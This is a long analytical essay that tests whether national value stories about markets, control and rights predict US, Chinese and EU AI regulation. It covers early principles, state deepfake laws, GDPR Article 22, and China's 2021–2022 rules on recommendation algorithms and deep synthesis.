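# Do national value stories predict how the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI?

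## Three national value stories and how to test them

AI regulation is the laws, orders and official guidance through which governments limit how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of the attention goes to the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the strongest AI models, and to the European Union, which has passed the AI Act, a single law that applies across the whole economy. Their rules differ in content and timing, and people often explain the differences by national character: Americans trust markets, the Chinese Communist Party wants control, and Europeans care about rights. Each of these explanations is a value story, meaning that it derives a government's AI policy from one national value.

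Value stories matter because officials act on them. A senator who thinks Beijing cares only about control will not expect China to limit a dangerous model, and will see little point in proposing joint limits. Evidence can partly settle whether that senator is right. All three governments have made AI policy for years, and a good story about what drives them should have let an observer predict roughly what they would do.

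### Bradford's three models

The most developed version is in *Digital Empires* (September 2023) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. The book covers the whole digital economy, including privacy, antitrust, online speech and AI.

Bradford calls the American model market-driven. Its adherents put free speech and incentives to innovate first, doubt that officials understand technology, and want the state to step in only for national security. In the state-driven Chinese model, the government seeks technological dominance, social stability and control over what citizens say to one another. In the rights-driven European model, governments must steer the digital economy to protect fundamental rights and a fair marketplace, and citizens hold those rights against the state as well as companies.

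She means this to explain the laws, not just to sort them. She argues that a government facing a hard trade-off tends to fall back on its founding principle. A few months before the book appeared, she applied the idea to AI in Foreign Affairs (2023), writing that the three approaches then emerging were "rooted in distinct values and incentives".

Bradford does not claim that any model exists in pure form. "Markets do not always win in the US," she writes, nor does the Chinese state control everything. In *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy*, a December 2023 interview from Groupe d’études géopolitiques, she pointed out that American venture capital helped build the Chinese technology sector, and that China's data protection law follows the European one in restricting what companies may do with personal data but exempts state surveillance. In an essay adapted from the book, she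 lists ways the US had also departed from its model, including restricting semiconductor exports, putting public money into chips and AI, and considering a TikTok ban.

So the claim is about tendencies, which makes it more believable and also harder to refute. Critics have mostly raised other objections. Tuchtfeld (2025), in *It’s Worth to Look Beyond the Empires*, admired the book's comparisons but objected that a world of three empires leaves out Brazil, where the Supreme Court has ordered platforms to take content down worldwide, and India, whose public systems for digital identity and payments Europeans now study. An article in Foreign Affairs (2024) found "a surprising degree of convergence" among President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the AI Act and China's recent rules, since all three aim to prevent misuse without holding back innovation. Sharing that aim is only thin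 agreement, because almost any government would endorse it, and two governments that share it can still disagree about whom to bind, and when.

### The slogan and the race

Critics sum up Europe's position with a cruder account than Bradford's, "The US innovates, China replicates, Europe regulates," and their main example is the AI Act, according to the International Monetary Fund's magazine (IMF, 2025). Taken literally, the slogan predicts binding AI rules from Europe and few or none from the United States or China.

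The line's claim about China was already out of date by then. The belief that China copies is old, and DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, lists the "culture of copycats" among common Western assumptions about the country. But QOSHE's *EU vows to "cut red tape" as US slams bloc's tech rules* (2025), a news story from that February, gives the line as the United States innovates, China "innovates some more" and Europe regulates. This version credits China with innovation but still leaves Europe as the only regulator.

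The slogan also implies that Europe lacks technology giants because it regulates. Bradford rejects this and blames a fragmented single market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract talent. Whether she is right does not affect the question of who regulates first.

According to the race story, the United States and China are racing for decisive superiority in AI, China will not restrain its own AI, and so any limit that Washington puts on American companies helps Beijing. Only the claim that China will not restrain itself relies on national character. The rest is an argument about incentives, and if a limit at home helps the rival, Chinese officials have the same reason as American ones to avoid limits. Bradford thinks fear of losing ground to China is part of why American officials hesitate to regulate technology companies strictly.

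### The stories in the Senate

Both kinds of story appeared when the U.S. Senate began to consider AI legislation. A Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six, about fifteen hours of testimony, and found "AI nationalism", in which industry witnesses, and then senators, treated the success of American AI companies as a defence of American values.

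The U.S. Senate transcript of the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, has several examples. Senator Chris Coons said that China insists its AI "reinforce the core values of the Chinese Communist Party", and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy. Senator Lindsey Graham told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that any world organisation for AI would fail without doing something about "the China part". The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said that Europe was ahead on social media and that America needed to lead.

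A month later the journalist Geoffrey Cain (2023) told another Judiciary subcommittee that Altman had been wrong to invite China, a "one-party authoritarian state", to help shape rules for AI. The next day a senator told the chamber that America must lead in setting AI standards and not cede that role to Xi Jinping and the Communist Party (Congressional Record, 2023). Their concerns about Chinese surveillance had a real basis, but surveillance alone does not show that China could not usefully help write AI rules. That also depends on what China's rules contain.

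The U.S. Senate hearing on election deepfakes on 16 April 2024 illustrates that step. According to the transcript, Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, said the United States leads in building the tools but not in regulating them, and that "even China" has more advanced rules. Senator Mazie Hirono asked whether any foreign rules might suit America. "Absolutely," said Colman, adding that the bare minimum was to tell people that something may be fake. Later Rijul Gupta, the head of a rival firm, recommended Bradford's book to the senators and cautioned them against "adopting regulation that China has put in place". Gupta did not say which Chinese regulation he meant or what was wrong with it, so he was judging it by its origin, whereas Colman had judged the rules by what they required.

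Leach takes Gupta's remark as a plea for a "hands off approach". That seems to me not quite what the transcript shows, because Gupta wanted legislation and had called Blumenthal's own plan a good start. Leach's study does establish that the stories were in use and that Bradford's careful models reached the Senate without her qualifications, but a study of testimony can't establish that the stories changed anyone's vote.

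### Who makes the rules

Testing these stories requires specifying whose acts count. A binding rule is a law, regulation or order that an authority can enforce against those it applies to. Soft law consists of principles, guidelines and voluntary commitments, which carry no legal penalty. All three governments produce both, through very different institutions and procedures.

In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, issues regulations that rank below them. Ministries and agencies write rules that rank lower still but also bind companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, drafted most of the country's AI rules at this lowest level, where no legislature has to vote.

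In the United States, Congress passes statutes, and a president who cannot get a statute passed can issue an executive order instructing federal agencies. The order binds companies only where a statute already gives the president that power, as with export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or know-how reach foreigners. The next president can revoke the order. States also pass their own laws, unless Congress preempts (overrides) them.

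The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council of member-state ministers must then agree on a text. That takes years and forces compromise. Bradford notes that France leans towards national security exceptions and industrial policy, while Germany is stricter on privacy.

These institutions could also explain much of what the value stories are meant to explain. An agency that doesn't need the legislature's approval can regulate a new technology quickly whatever its country values, and a deadlocked Congress will pass few laws even if most of its members want them. American state laws further complicate the test. They should count as American rules, with the level of government noted, because a national faith in markets should shape California's laws as well as federal ones.

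### Values, priorities and stories

A value is a lasting preference, such as the European attachment to privacy. A priority is what a government puts first at a given moment, and it can change within a year while the value stays the same. A story is a claim about a value or a priority, and it may come from a rival, a lobbyist or the government itself.

People easily mistake one priority for another. Csernatoni observes in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the EU regards setting a global standard as a pivotal aim of the AI Act. That is an ambition for influence, which the word "rights" does not cover. Bradford's own account of China's crackdown on technology companies from late 2020 includes several priorities: spreading wealth more evenly, answering public anger at the platforms, steering investment towards strategic industries, and restoring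 the state's hold on firms that had grown too powerful. Only the last of these is control in the ordinary sense.

### Five questions

Each story is testable only if it implies an answer to a question that can be checked against the record. The five questions below meet this condition, and each is listed with the answers the stories most naturally imply.

| Question | Markets (United States) | Control (China) | Rights (EU) | Race story |
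|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who binds companies first? | Washington comes last, if it acts at all | Beijing acts early on speech, later on other matters | Brussels comes first, with a broad law | Neither Washington nor Beijing moves alone |
| Whom do the first rules protect? | Innovators and speakers, against government | The Party and public order | Individuals, against companies and the state | The national lead |
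| Will the state pull a commercial model off the market? | No, except for national security | Yes, over political content | Yes, over breaches of rights | No, if the model is a leading one |
| Do rules tighten or loosen when competition sharpens? | They loosen | Speech rules hold; others may loosen | They hold | They loosen in both countries |
| Does the state bind itself? | Yes, outside national security | No | Yes | No, least of all its armed forces |

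The slogan answers only the first question, and its answer is Europe.

Some of these answers are firmer than others. The third question concerns general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots, and especially frontier models, the most capable of their time. The market story has two versions here. In the plain version, officials let companies decide what to sell. Bradford's version makes an exception for national security, which also appears in *The three empires of our digital world*, Oxford University Press's summary of the book. If Washington ever stopped the sale of a model on security grounds, that would contradict the plain version but not Bradford's. It would still weaken Bradford's version, because once officials can describe any powerful model as a security matter, the exception covers most of the cases people care about.

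Bradford's account of China supports two answers to the fourth question, because she says its government has two goals, technological dominance and political control. The first is a reason to loosen the rules when competition increases, and the second is a reason not to. The table's answer, that rules on speech hold while others may be loosened, is a reasonable reading of her account but not the only one. The European answer is clearer, because if rights come first, a bad year for European industry should not weaken the rules that protect those rights.

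The fifth question best distinguishes the stories. Distrust of government is central to the American model as Bradford describes it, so a consistently market-minded legislature would restrain police and welfare agencies at least as readily as companies. The European model leads to the same prediction for a different reason. Only the control story and the race story predict that the state will exempt itself from the rules it sets for others.

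### Fixing the predictions in advance

Each story's predictions have to be settled before anyone looks at the record, because a reader who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a value that fits it. For example, a reader could attribute a strict European law to the EU's concern for rights, and if the EU then postponed the law, attribute the delay to a wish to protect those rights properly.

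Bradford already knew about the European Commission's draft AI Act and China's early rules on algorithms when she wrote, and in the 2023 essay she expected the EU to adopt the Act later that year. The draft and the early rules helped shape her models, so the models' fit with them isn't evidence of predictive success. Those events can still count against a story that doesn't fit them, and they count heavily against the slogan, which people were still repeating in 2025 even though the earlier record was publicly available. Only what governments did after September 2023 can show that a story predicted correctly.

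Bradford also made a forecast, which should be scored separately. In the December 2023 interview, she saw Biden's order as a sign that America was moving towards European-style regulation, but warned that the next election might interrupt this. Tuchtfeld, writing in 2025, judged that the hoped-for alignment had not happened, and saw the second Trump administration as an "odd variant" of the state-driven model. But a return to deregulation would support the market model and count against the forecast, so the two are unlikely to both be right.

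The hardest problem is that the same value word can be used to explain opposite policies. Bradford explains the light regulation that Chinese technology companies once enjoyed as a bargain in which the firms grew freely and in return watched and censored their users for the Party. She explains the crackdown that followed as the state cementing its control. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but together they make "control" fit both lax and strict rules, so no one could have used it to predict which to expect.

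The term "markets" can be used just as loosely. At the deepfake hearing, Blumenthal described a framework that included an independent oversight body and required companies to get a licence before deploying a model. Gupta, a self-described believer in the free market, closed by recommending the market-driven approach and calling it "not dissimilar" to the legislation the senators had proposed. Gupta did not say which proposal, but if it was the licensing framework, "market-driven" covered a system in which companies need government permission to release a product.

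Testing these stories requires narrow definitions, even if they are a little artificial. A rule counts as control when it gives the state power over what people may say, see or publish. It counts as protection when its main effect is to shield users, workers or customers from a company, even if a state agency enforces it. Without that distinction, every binding rule, including the AI Act, would count as state control. A rule counts for the market story when it lets the company that made a product decide whether to release it. A story gets credit only where a competing story would have predicted something different.

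## Before 2021: principles everywhere, binding laws in a few places

Between 2017 and 2020, China, the United States and the EU all published very similar principles for AI. Binding rules were rarer and covered only particular uses, such as automated loan refusals or faked videos of candidates. Several were part of laws on privacy, shopping or elections, so a search for "AI laws" would miss them. These principles and rules all predate Bradford's book, so they can't confirm her models.

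### Beijing's plan and its first rules

The State Council released China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. It is mostly an industrial plan, which aims for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It also calls for the first ethical norms and regulations "in some areas" by 2020, an initial body of AI laws by 2025 and a more comprehensive one by 2030. The planners wanted work on safety laws to start with uses such as self-driving vehicles and service robots.

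China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan combines markets with state control. One of its four basic principles is "Market-Dominant", under which companies choose the technology and the state plans, supports and polices the market. The planners also hoped AI would let officials "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" to keep society stable.

On 17 June 2019, an expert committee connected to China's Ministry of Science and Technology published eight governance principles, which carried no penalties. Under the principles in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), developers should remove bias from data and algorithms, people should be able to withdraw consent to the use of their data, and AI systems should become open to audit.

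The first enforceable duties came from other bodies. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the E-Commerce Law in August 2018. Article 18 requires sellers who tailor search results to a shopper's habits to offer untailored results as well. This rule protects customers from companies, and it took effect a year before China's first rules on deepfakes. It is only one article in a long statute, but it doesn't fit the expectation that Beijing would regulate speech first.

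The deepfake provisions are in the rules on online audio and video services, *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and two other government bodies issued them on 18 November 2019, and they took effect on 1 January 2020. In December 2019 the CAC issued its *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), which bind platforms that push personalised content. Article 12 requires these platforms to build the official content standards into their recommendation models and to let staff intervene and users choose. This is control in the narrow sense, though letting users choose gives them a small protection.

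In May 2020, China's legislature also passed a new Civil Code, in force from 2021. Article 1019 forbids anyone to violate a person's rights in their own likeness by forging it with information technology, and the person depicted can sue.

### Washington holds back and some states don't

President Trump's executive order of 11 February 2019, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), made American leadership in AI federal policy. Under the order, agencies had to reduce barriers to the technology while protecting civil liberties and privacy. It imposed no requirements on companies. It defined artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", a definition that fits only a document about the government's own spending and research.

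The order gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget 180 days to write guidance for regulators. The office published the final text, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), on 17 November 2020, about fifteen months late. Agencies were to avoid anything that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and to consider a new rule only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. The ten principles include fairness, disclosure and safety, but as matters for agencies to weigh. Although the memo opens by praising federalism, the office also suggested that agencies might use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative" state laws. In *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, Brookings found the guidance reasoned and its scope sensible but worried about its long-term effect on regulation.

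The market story, including its exception for national security, predicted US policy well here. On 6 January 2020, while the White House was urging regulators to hold back, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export certain software that automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images. The requirement covered every country except Canada.

At the state level, however, Illinois passed its *Biometric Information Privacy Act* in 2008, long before the recent AI boom. Before collecting a fingerprint or face scan, a company must tell the person in writing why it is doing so and get a written release. People can sue over violations and recover $1,000 for negligence or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless breach, or their actual losses if those are greater. Under the state's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (2019), employers that use AI to assess recorded interviews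 must notify applicants, explain roughly how the system works and get their consent. Applicants can have their videos deleted within 30 days. The interview act is much weaker than the biometric law because it states no penalty.

A California law that took effect in July 2019 made it illegal to use a bot that hides its artificial identity to sell something or sway a vote. In May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using face recognition.

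The San Francisco ordinance binds government but not private companies, as American distrust of government would predict. The Illinois biometric law instead binds private companies and exempts state and local agencies, and even their contractors. No single American value explains both laws, and a market-minded legislature would be unlikely to have passed the Illinois one.

### Europe's older law

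Europe had the oldest rule on automated decisions, Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive, which Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced on 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can still demand that a human review the decision. The article covers public bodies as well as companies, and companies that breach it can be fined up to 4 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

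This rule is the best evidence for the rights story in this period. It came first, protects individuals, and binds the state. Its weak point is the word "solely", which excludes any decision in which an official or bank clerk takes a real part. The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 only in December 2023, so its exact scope was unclear for years.

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines list seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability, but companies were free to ignore them. To create enforceable duties specific to AI, the Commission had to propose a new law, which became the AI Act.

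### Three deepfake rules from one year

Texas, California and China all regulated deepfakes in 2019, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

| | Texas | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 September 2019 | 1 January 2020 | 1 January 2020 |
| What it banned | Making a video that falsely shows a real person doing something, and having it published within 30 days of an election, to hurt a candidate or sway the result | Distributing deceptively altered images, audio or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election, to damage the candidate or deceive voters | Unlabelled inauthentic audio or video made with deep learning or similar tools, at any time, and any fake news made with them |
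| Did a label make it legal? | No such exemption | Yes | Yes, except for fake news |
| Who had to comply | The maker of the video | Distributors, with exemptions for satire and, on conditions, news media | Users and platforms |
| Whom it protected | Candidates and voters | Candidates and voters | Viewers, people depicted and the state |
| Penalty | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine | Civil suit by the candidate | Penalties under existing internet laws, and criminal charges where the act is already a crime |

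Texas moved first, passing *S.B. No. 751* (2019) by 31 votes to 0 in the Senate and 141 to 3 in the House. The offence is a Class A misdemeanour, the most serious kind below a felony. TCPAWorld's *Texas Did It First* (2024) points out that a court later struck down a neighbouring subsection on false campaign messages, so it is unclear whether the law would survive a challenge.

California's version is more cautious. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) requires actual malice, meaning that the distributor knew the material was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The candidate must prove the case by clear and convincing evidence. The law was due to expire on 1 January 2023, but *Assembly Bill No. 972* (2022) postponed that date. Marc Berman, who wrote the 2019 bill, said the state had to act because of "total inaction at the federal level", according to the California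 Assembly Democratic Caucus (2019). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two New California Laws Tackle Deepfake Videos in Politics and Porn* (2019) covers both this law and a companion law on pornographic deepfakes.

Neither American election law puts duties on platforms. California's expressly preserves Section 230, the federal provision that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. China's rules, by contrast, put most of the duties on platforms. Under Article 12, platforms must use detection technology, stop the spread of unlawful content, keep records and report the content to the authorities. Article 10 also requires a security assessment before a platform launches a deep-learning audio or video service that could mobilise the public.

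The control story explains much of this. Article 11 bans "fake news" made with these tools without defining it, and allows platforms to repost news video only from state-approved outlets. But the labelling duty makes sense only as a protection for viewers. A platform that finds an unlabelled fake must stop spreading it, and may restore it once it carries a prominent label. A censor who objected to the content would have no reason to allow that. California has a similar rule, under which an otherwise illegal clip is legal if it carries the words "This video has been manipulated".

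### The same words in different countries

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 sets of guidelines and found that privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of them. The sample includes one government-backed text from each of the three powers: the EU expert group's guidelines, an Obama administration report from 2016, and the *Beijing AI Principles*, which China's science ministry supported. In Hagendorff's table, all three cover accountability, fairness, transparency and safety, but only the European and Chinese texts cover privacy and human oversight.

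That result is weaker than it looks. Hagendorff normally counted a topic only if a text discussed it in at least a paragraph, but in very short texts a mention was enough. The Beijing principles run to 766 words and the American report to nearly 23,000, so the same phrase could count in the first but not in the second.

*The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) covered a larger sample of 84 documents. Five principles each appeared in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. No principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed on what the shared terms meant and who had to act on them. The governments of 42 countries also formally adopted the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in May 2019. That June, the G20, which includes the United States, China and the EU, adopted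 principles drawn from them, according to CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20*.

Hagendorff concludes that ethics guidelines most often do not change what developers do, because nothing happens to those who ignore them. Principles and binding rules can also differ widely within one government, as they did in China. In June 2019 its expert committee asked developers to respect privacy and the individual's right to choose. Five months later the audio and video rules, which Mok (2020) summarises in *Provisions for the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services*, required platforms to verify users' real identities and to refuse publishing services to anyone who would not give theirs. The meaning of "transparency" also varied between countries, since an American agency in 2020 was expected to consider it, while a Chinese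 video platform had to provide it by attaching a label.

### What outsiders expected of China

Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing investor who once ran Google's business in China, told a large Western readership in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that Chinese officials would tolerate flaws in new technology in order to deploy it quickly. The 2017 plan's industrial targets support that claim, but Lee's account leaves out the plan's legal timetable. Beijing met the first deadline in that timetable, at least in the modest sense that it had some norms and regulations by 2020.

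Foreign reporting on the deepfake rules was broadly accurate but imprecise. In *China announces new rules for online video and audio content* (2019), Reuters led with the ban on fake news and reported that "any use" of AI or virtual reality had to be clearly marked. But Article 11 requires a mark only on inauthentic material, so a film studio that used AI to clean up a genuine recording would not have to mark it.

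The Party can largely break such rules whenever it likes, which matters for whether they bind the state. But a Chinese company lacks the Party's power, and the regulator can punish it for ignoring them. The Party's power was a common reason to ignore such rules, and Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found foreign analysts still dismissing Chinese AI rules for that reason years later.

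Sheehan also identifies the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Central Committee issued it on 7 December 2020, more than a year after the CAC ordered platforms to label deepfakes. The document gave early notice of the rules on both subjects that followed in 2021 and 2022.

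## 2021 and 2022: China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes

The Party's Central Committee singled out recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in December 2020, and within two years each had its own regulation. A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses which posts, goods, prices or tasks a person sees. The CAC drafted both regulations as departmental rules, without a vote in the legislature. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, calls China the first country to put detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI. That claim holds if the emphasis is on "detailed", because Europe's older right against automated decisions is a single article with a narrow scope.

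### The recommendation rules

The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021. It issued the final text on 31 December, jointly with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator, and the rules took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover software that generates, personalises, ranks or filters content and software that dispatches workers (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022).

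The duties on content come first. Platforms must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a Party phrase for uplifting and patriotic material. Article 11 requires them to set up ways for staff to intervene by hand, and to feature approved material on front pages, in pop-up windows and in lists of trending searches. A platform that carries news needs a permit, and may not invent news or pass on reports from outlets that aren't on the state's list. Article 14 forbids platforms to rig trending lists or search results to sway public opinion. Together, Articles 11 and 14 are control in the narrow sense, because they require platforms to steer readers towards approved material and forbid them to steer readers for their own purposes.

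The chapter on users, by contrast, sets out protections for them. Article 17 requires platforms to offer either recommendations that ignore a user's personal traits or an easy way to turn recommendations off, which must take effect immediately. Users can also delete the tags that a platform uses to profile them. If an algorithm has a major effect on someone's rights or interests, the company must give that person an explanation. The CAC's 2019 content rules had required platforms to let users choose, but didn't specify what the choice was.

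Article 20 covers platforms that hand out work, such as food delivery apps. They must protect workers' lawful pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay and working hours. The article sets no numerical standards, such as a minimum time allowed for a delivery, so platforms and officials have to decide what counts as an improvement.

Article 21 bans unreasonable differences in price or other terms based on a shopper's tastes and buying habits. Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending, and Article 18 repeats the rule against addictive algorithms specifically for children.

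Between the draft and the final text, officials added articles on protecting older users from fraud and on monopolistic conduct, but cut a line that would have barred "discriminatory or biased user tags".

The penalties are small and uneven. A company that breaks the rules on addictive design or the off switch gets a warning and an order to fix the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, officials suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most about $16,000 at the time. The articles on approved content, workers and prices carry no fines of their own, and officials punish breaches under other laws. Penalties for unfair pricing can be much larger, because the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, contains a similar ban and allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover. It is harder to find a law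 that would give equally strong protection to delivery workers, many of whom have no proper contract.

### The deep synthesis rules

Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for AI-generated or AI-altered text, sound, images and video, including deepfakes. The CAC published draft rules on 28 January 2022 and issued the final version with the industry and police ministries on 25 November, to take effect on 10 January 2023. *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), the English text in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists question-answering software, voice cloning, music generation, face swapping and 3D scenes in the definition. On paper, Chinese rules therefore already covered chatbots when ChatGPT appeared five days after the CAC issued the final version.

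Providers must embed an unobtrusive technical mark in everything their tools generate or edit. They must also add a conspicuous label to anything that might mislead the public, such as a cloned voice, a swapped face or text that imitates a human writer. For other output, they need only offer users a way to add a conspicuous label. Nobody may remove or hide the marks. The new rules start with the company that supplies the tool, while the 2019 rules had left labelling to the people who posted fakes and the platforms that carried them.

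The deepfake rules extend real-name registration, an older Chinese practice, to AI tools. Providers must verify each user through a phone number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service, and may not let unverified users publish. Verified names help the police find both fraudsters who clone the voice of a victim's relative and people who make videos mocking officials.

The consent rule protects people whose faces or voices are edited. Providers of the editing tools must prompt users to notify those people and get their separate consent, but do not have to check whether anyone consented.

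The provisions ban anyone from using the tools to endanger national security, "harm the image of the nation", disturb economic or social order, or produce fake news. Providers must review both what users enter and what the tools produce, keep records, and report illegal material to the authorities. The provisions do not exempt satire, as California's law on election deepfakes did.

The regulation sets no fines and instead refers to penalties in other laws. Its practical force comes from two other articles. One requires app stores to check that a deep synthesis service has completed its security assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove services that break the rules. The other lets officials make a provider stop registering new users when they see a larger security risk.

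### How the algorithm registry works

Both regulations rely on the algorithm registry, a government database in which providers must file information about certain algorithms. The procedure in the recommendation rules has these steps:

1. The provider works out whether it has to file. The duty covers services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", phrases that Chinese regulators apply widely. The first batch of filings included apps that recommend parenting tips.
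2. Within ten working days of launching the service, the provider submits its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication.
3. If the papers are complete, the CAC or its provincial office must accept the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it must refuse and explain why.
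4. The provider displays the number on its app or website with a link to the public entry, and updates the filing within ten working days of any change.

The deep synthesis rules extended the filing requirement to companies that supply the underlying technology to other providers. Because each algorithm needs its own filing, some companies have had to complete more than five for one product.

The public sees very little of this. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the first thirty entries, which the CAC released in August 2022, and found that most were a single page with six short answers. The entry for trending searches on Weibo, a social media site, describes an easily guessed formula that adds search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplies the total by a rate of interaction.

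Sheehan and Du then read the registry's user manual, which includes screenshots of the forms that companies fill in. Companies have to name every open-source and in-house dataset they trained the algorithm on, with its source, and disclose whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. They also upload a confidential security self-assessment, whose required contents are unclear. Sheehan later suggested that it was probably modeled on a 2018 CAC document about online services that can influence public opinion, in which case it would mostly concern censorship. The forms do not require source code, though some foreign observers had assumed that the state now had it.

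It is unclear whether officials could use the information they received. At one meeting with the CAC, ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms in metaphors and simple language. Sheehan and Du still saw some value in the exercise, because officials who know which datasets and algorithms exist can work out what to ask for next.

### Where the provisions came from

Sheehan worked backwards from the finished texts, tracing their terms through state newspapers and earlier rules and speaking to advisers who had worked on the drafts. Xi Jinping does not appear to have directed either regulation. Mid-level officials at the CAC did most of the work, with help from legal scholars, engineers and companies. A single regulation may involve consulting more than a hundred experts.

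The phrase "algorithmic recommendation" became common in state media during a campaign against ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. Its news app Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), which chose stories based on what each reader liked, was China's most popular by 2016. That December the founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app should not try to instil values and did not need an editor-in-chief. Within days the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied that algorithms made editors-in-chief more necessary. In September 2017 the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, over vulgar content, copyright and the trapping of readers in an "information cocoon".

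Regulators punished ByteDance before any rule on algorithms existed. The CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers in December 2017, and two days later the app replaced its default feed of social news with one promoting the Party's line. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned a ByteDance app for jokes. Zhang apologised publicly. Sheehan accepts that some of the critics' complaints were valid, since these apps carried deceptive medical advertisements and near-pornographic material. But he concludes that the Party was mainly concerned about no longer having a person it could hold responsible for choosing the news.

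The protection of delivery workers had a separate origin. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long report that drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists. It described how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, which together held 98 per cent of the market, set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights, and some died. The article spread at once, and Ele.me responded by letting customers offer to wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as shifting the burden onto them. In July 2021 seven agencies told platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" for setting delivery times, and a month later the CAC put worker protection into its draft rules.

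This is the best-supported link in Sheehan's account, because advisers on the draft told him that the article and the outcry had led to the provision. The workers' own efforts were less successful. Police often detained the leaders of delivery strikes, and in early 2021 they arrested a prominent organiser shortly after a driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages.

A celebrity scandal brought deepfakes to the authorities' attention. In February 2019 an internet user posted a television clip in which one famous actress's face had been replaced with another's. Two months later legislators proposed a ban on forged likenesses, which later entered the Civil Code. That August a face-swapping app called Zao topped the Chinese app charts and alarmed the public again. The CAC issued its first deepfake rules in November.

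The change of vocabulary came from Tencent, the owner of WeChat, which had films and games to protect. In May 2020 its research institute published a report in which it called "deepfake" an unscientific label for all AI-generated media and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. The Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" in December 2020, but by January 2022 the CAC had put Tencent's term in the title of its draft. Sheehan could not establish how it got there. He suspects that the report partly backfired, because Tencent had listed so many useful kinds of synthetic media that officials may have decided to regulate all of them.

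He offers two possible sources for the registry. In 2016 the legal scholar Liu Deliang called for a registry after a student died following bogus treatment that he had found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's main search engine. During the drafting, another expert pointed to a New York City directory of the algorithms that city agencies use. Both are only plausible influences, since Chinese officials have long kept registers of many things, from books to building projects, and the CAC had created one for blockchains in 2019.

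### Sheehan's four motives

In his earlier paper, from July 2023, Sheehan ranked the goals behind these rules. The most important is to make the technology serve the Party's agenda, above all control of information and the political stability that depends on it. The second is to deal with AI's social, ethical and economic effects on people in China, a goal he thinks foreigners often overlook. The third is to create conditions for China to lead the world in AI. The last is leadership in AI governance, which he calls a "nice-to-have".

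He has two reasons for putting it there. First, a government trying to impress the world would not have started with recommendation algorithms, which hardly figure in international debates about AI. The regulation on them does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and "deep synthesis" was unknown abroad. Second, Chinese policy advisers described going first as a burden. They had hoped to study the EU's AI Act before writing their own rules, but it was taking too long. Both points are good evidence about the choices of 2021 and 2022, though they can't rule out that officials came to value leadership more once foreigners began to notice their rules.

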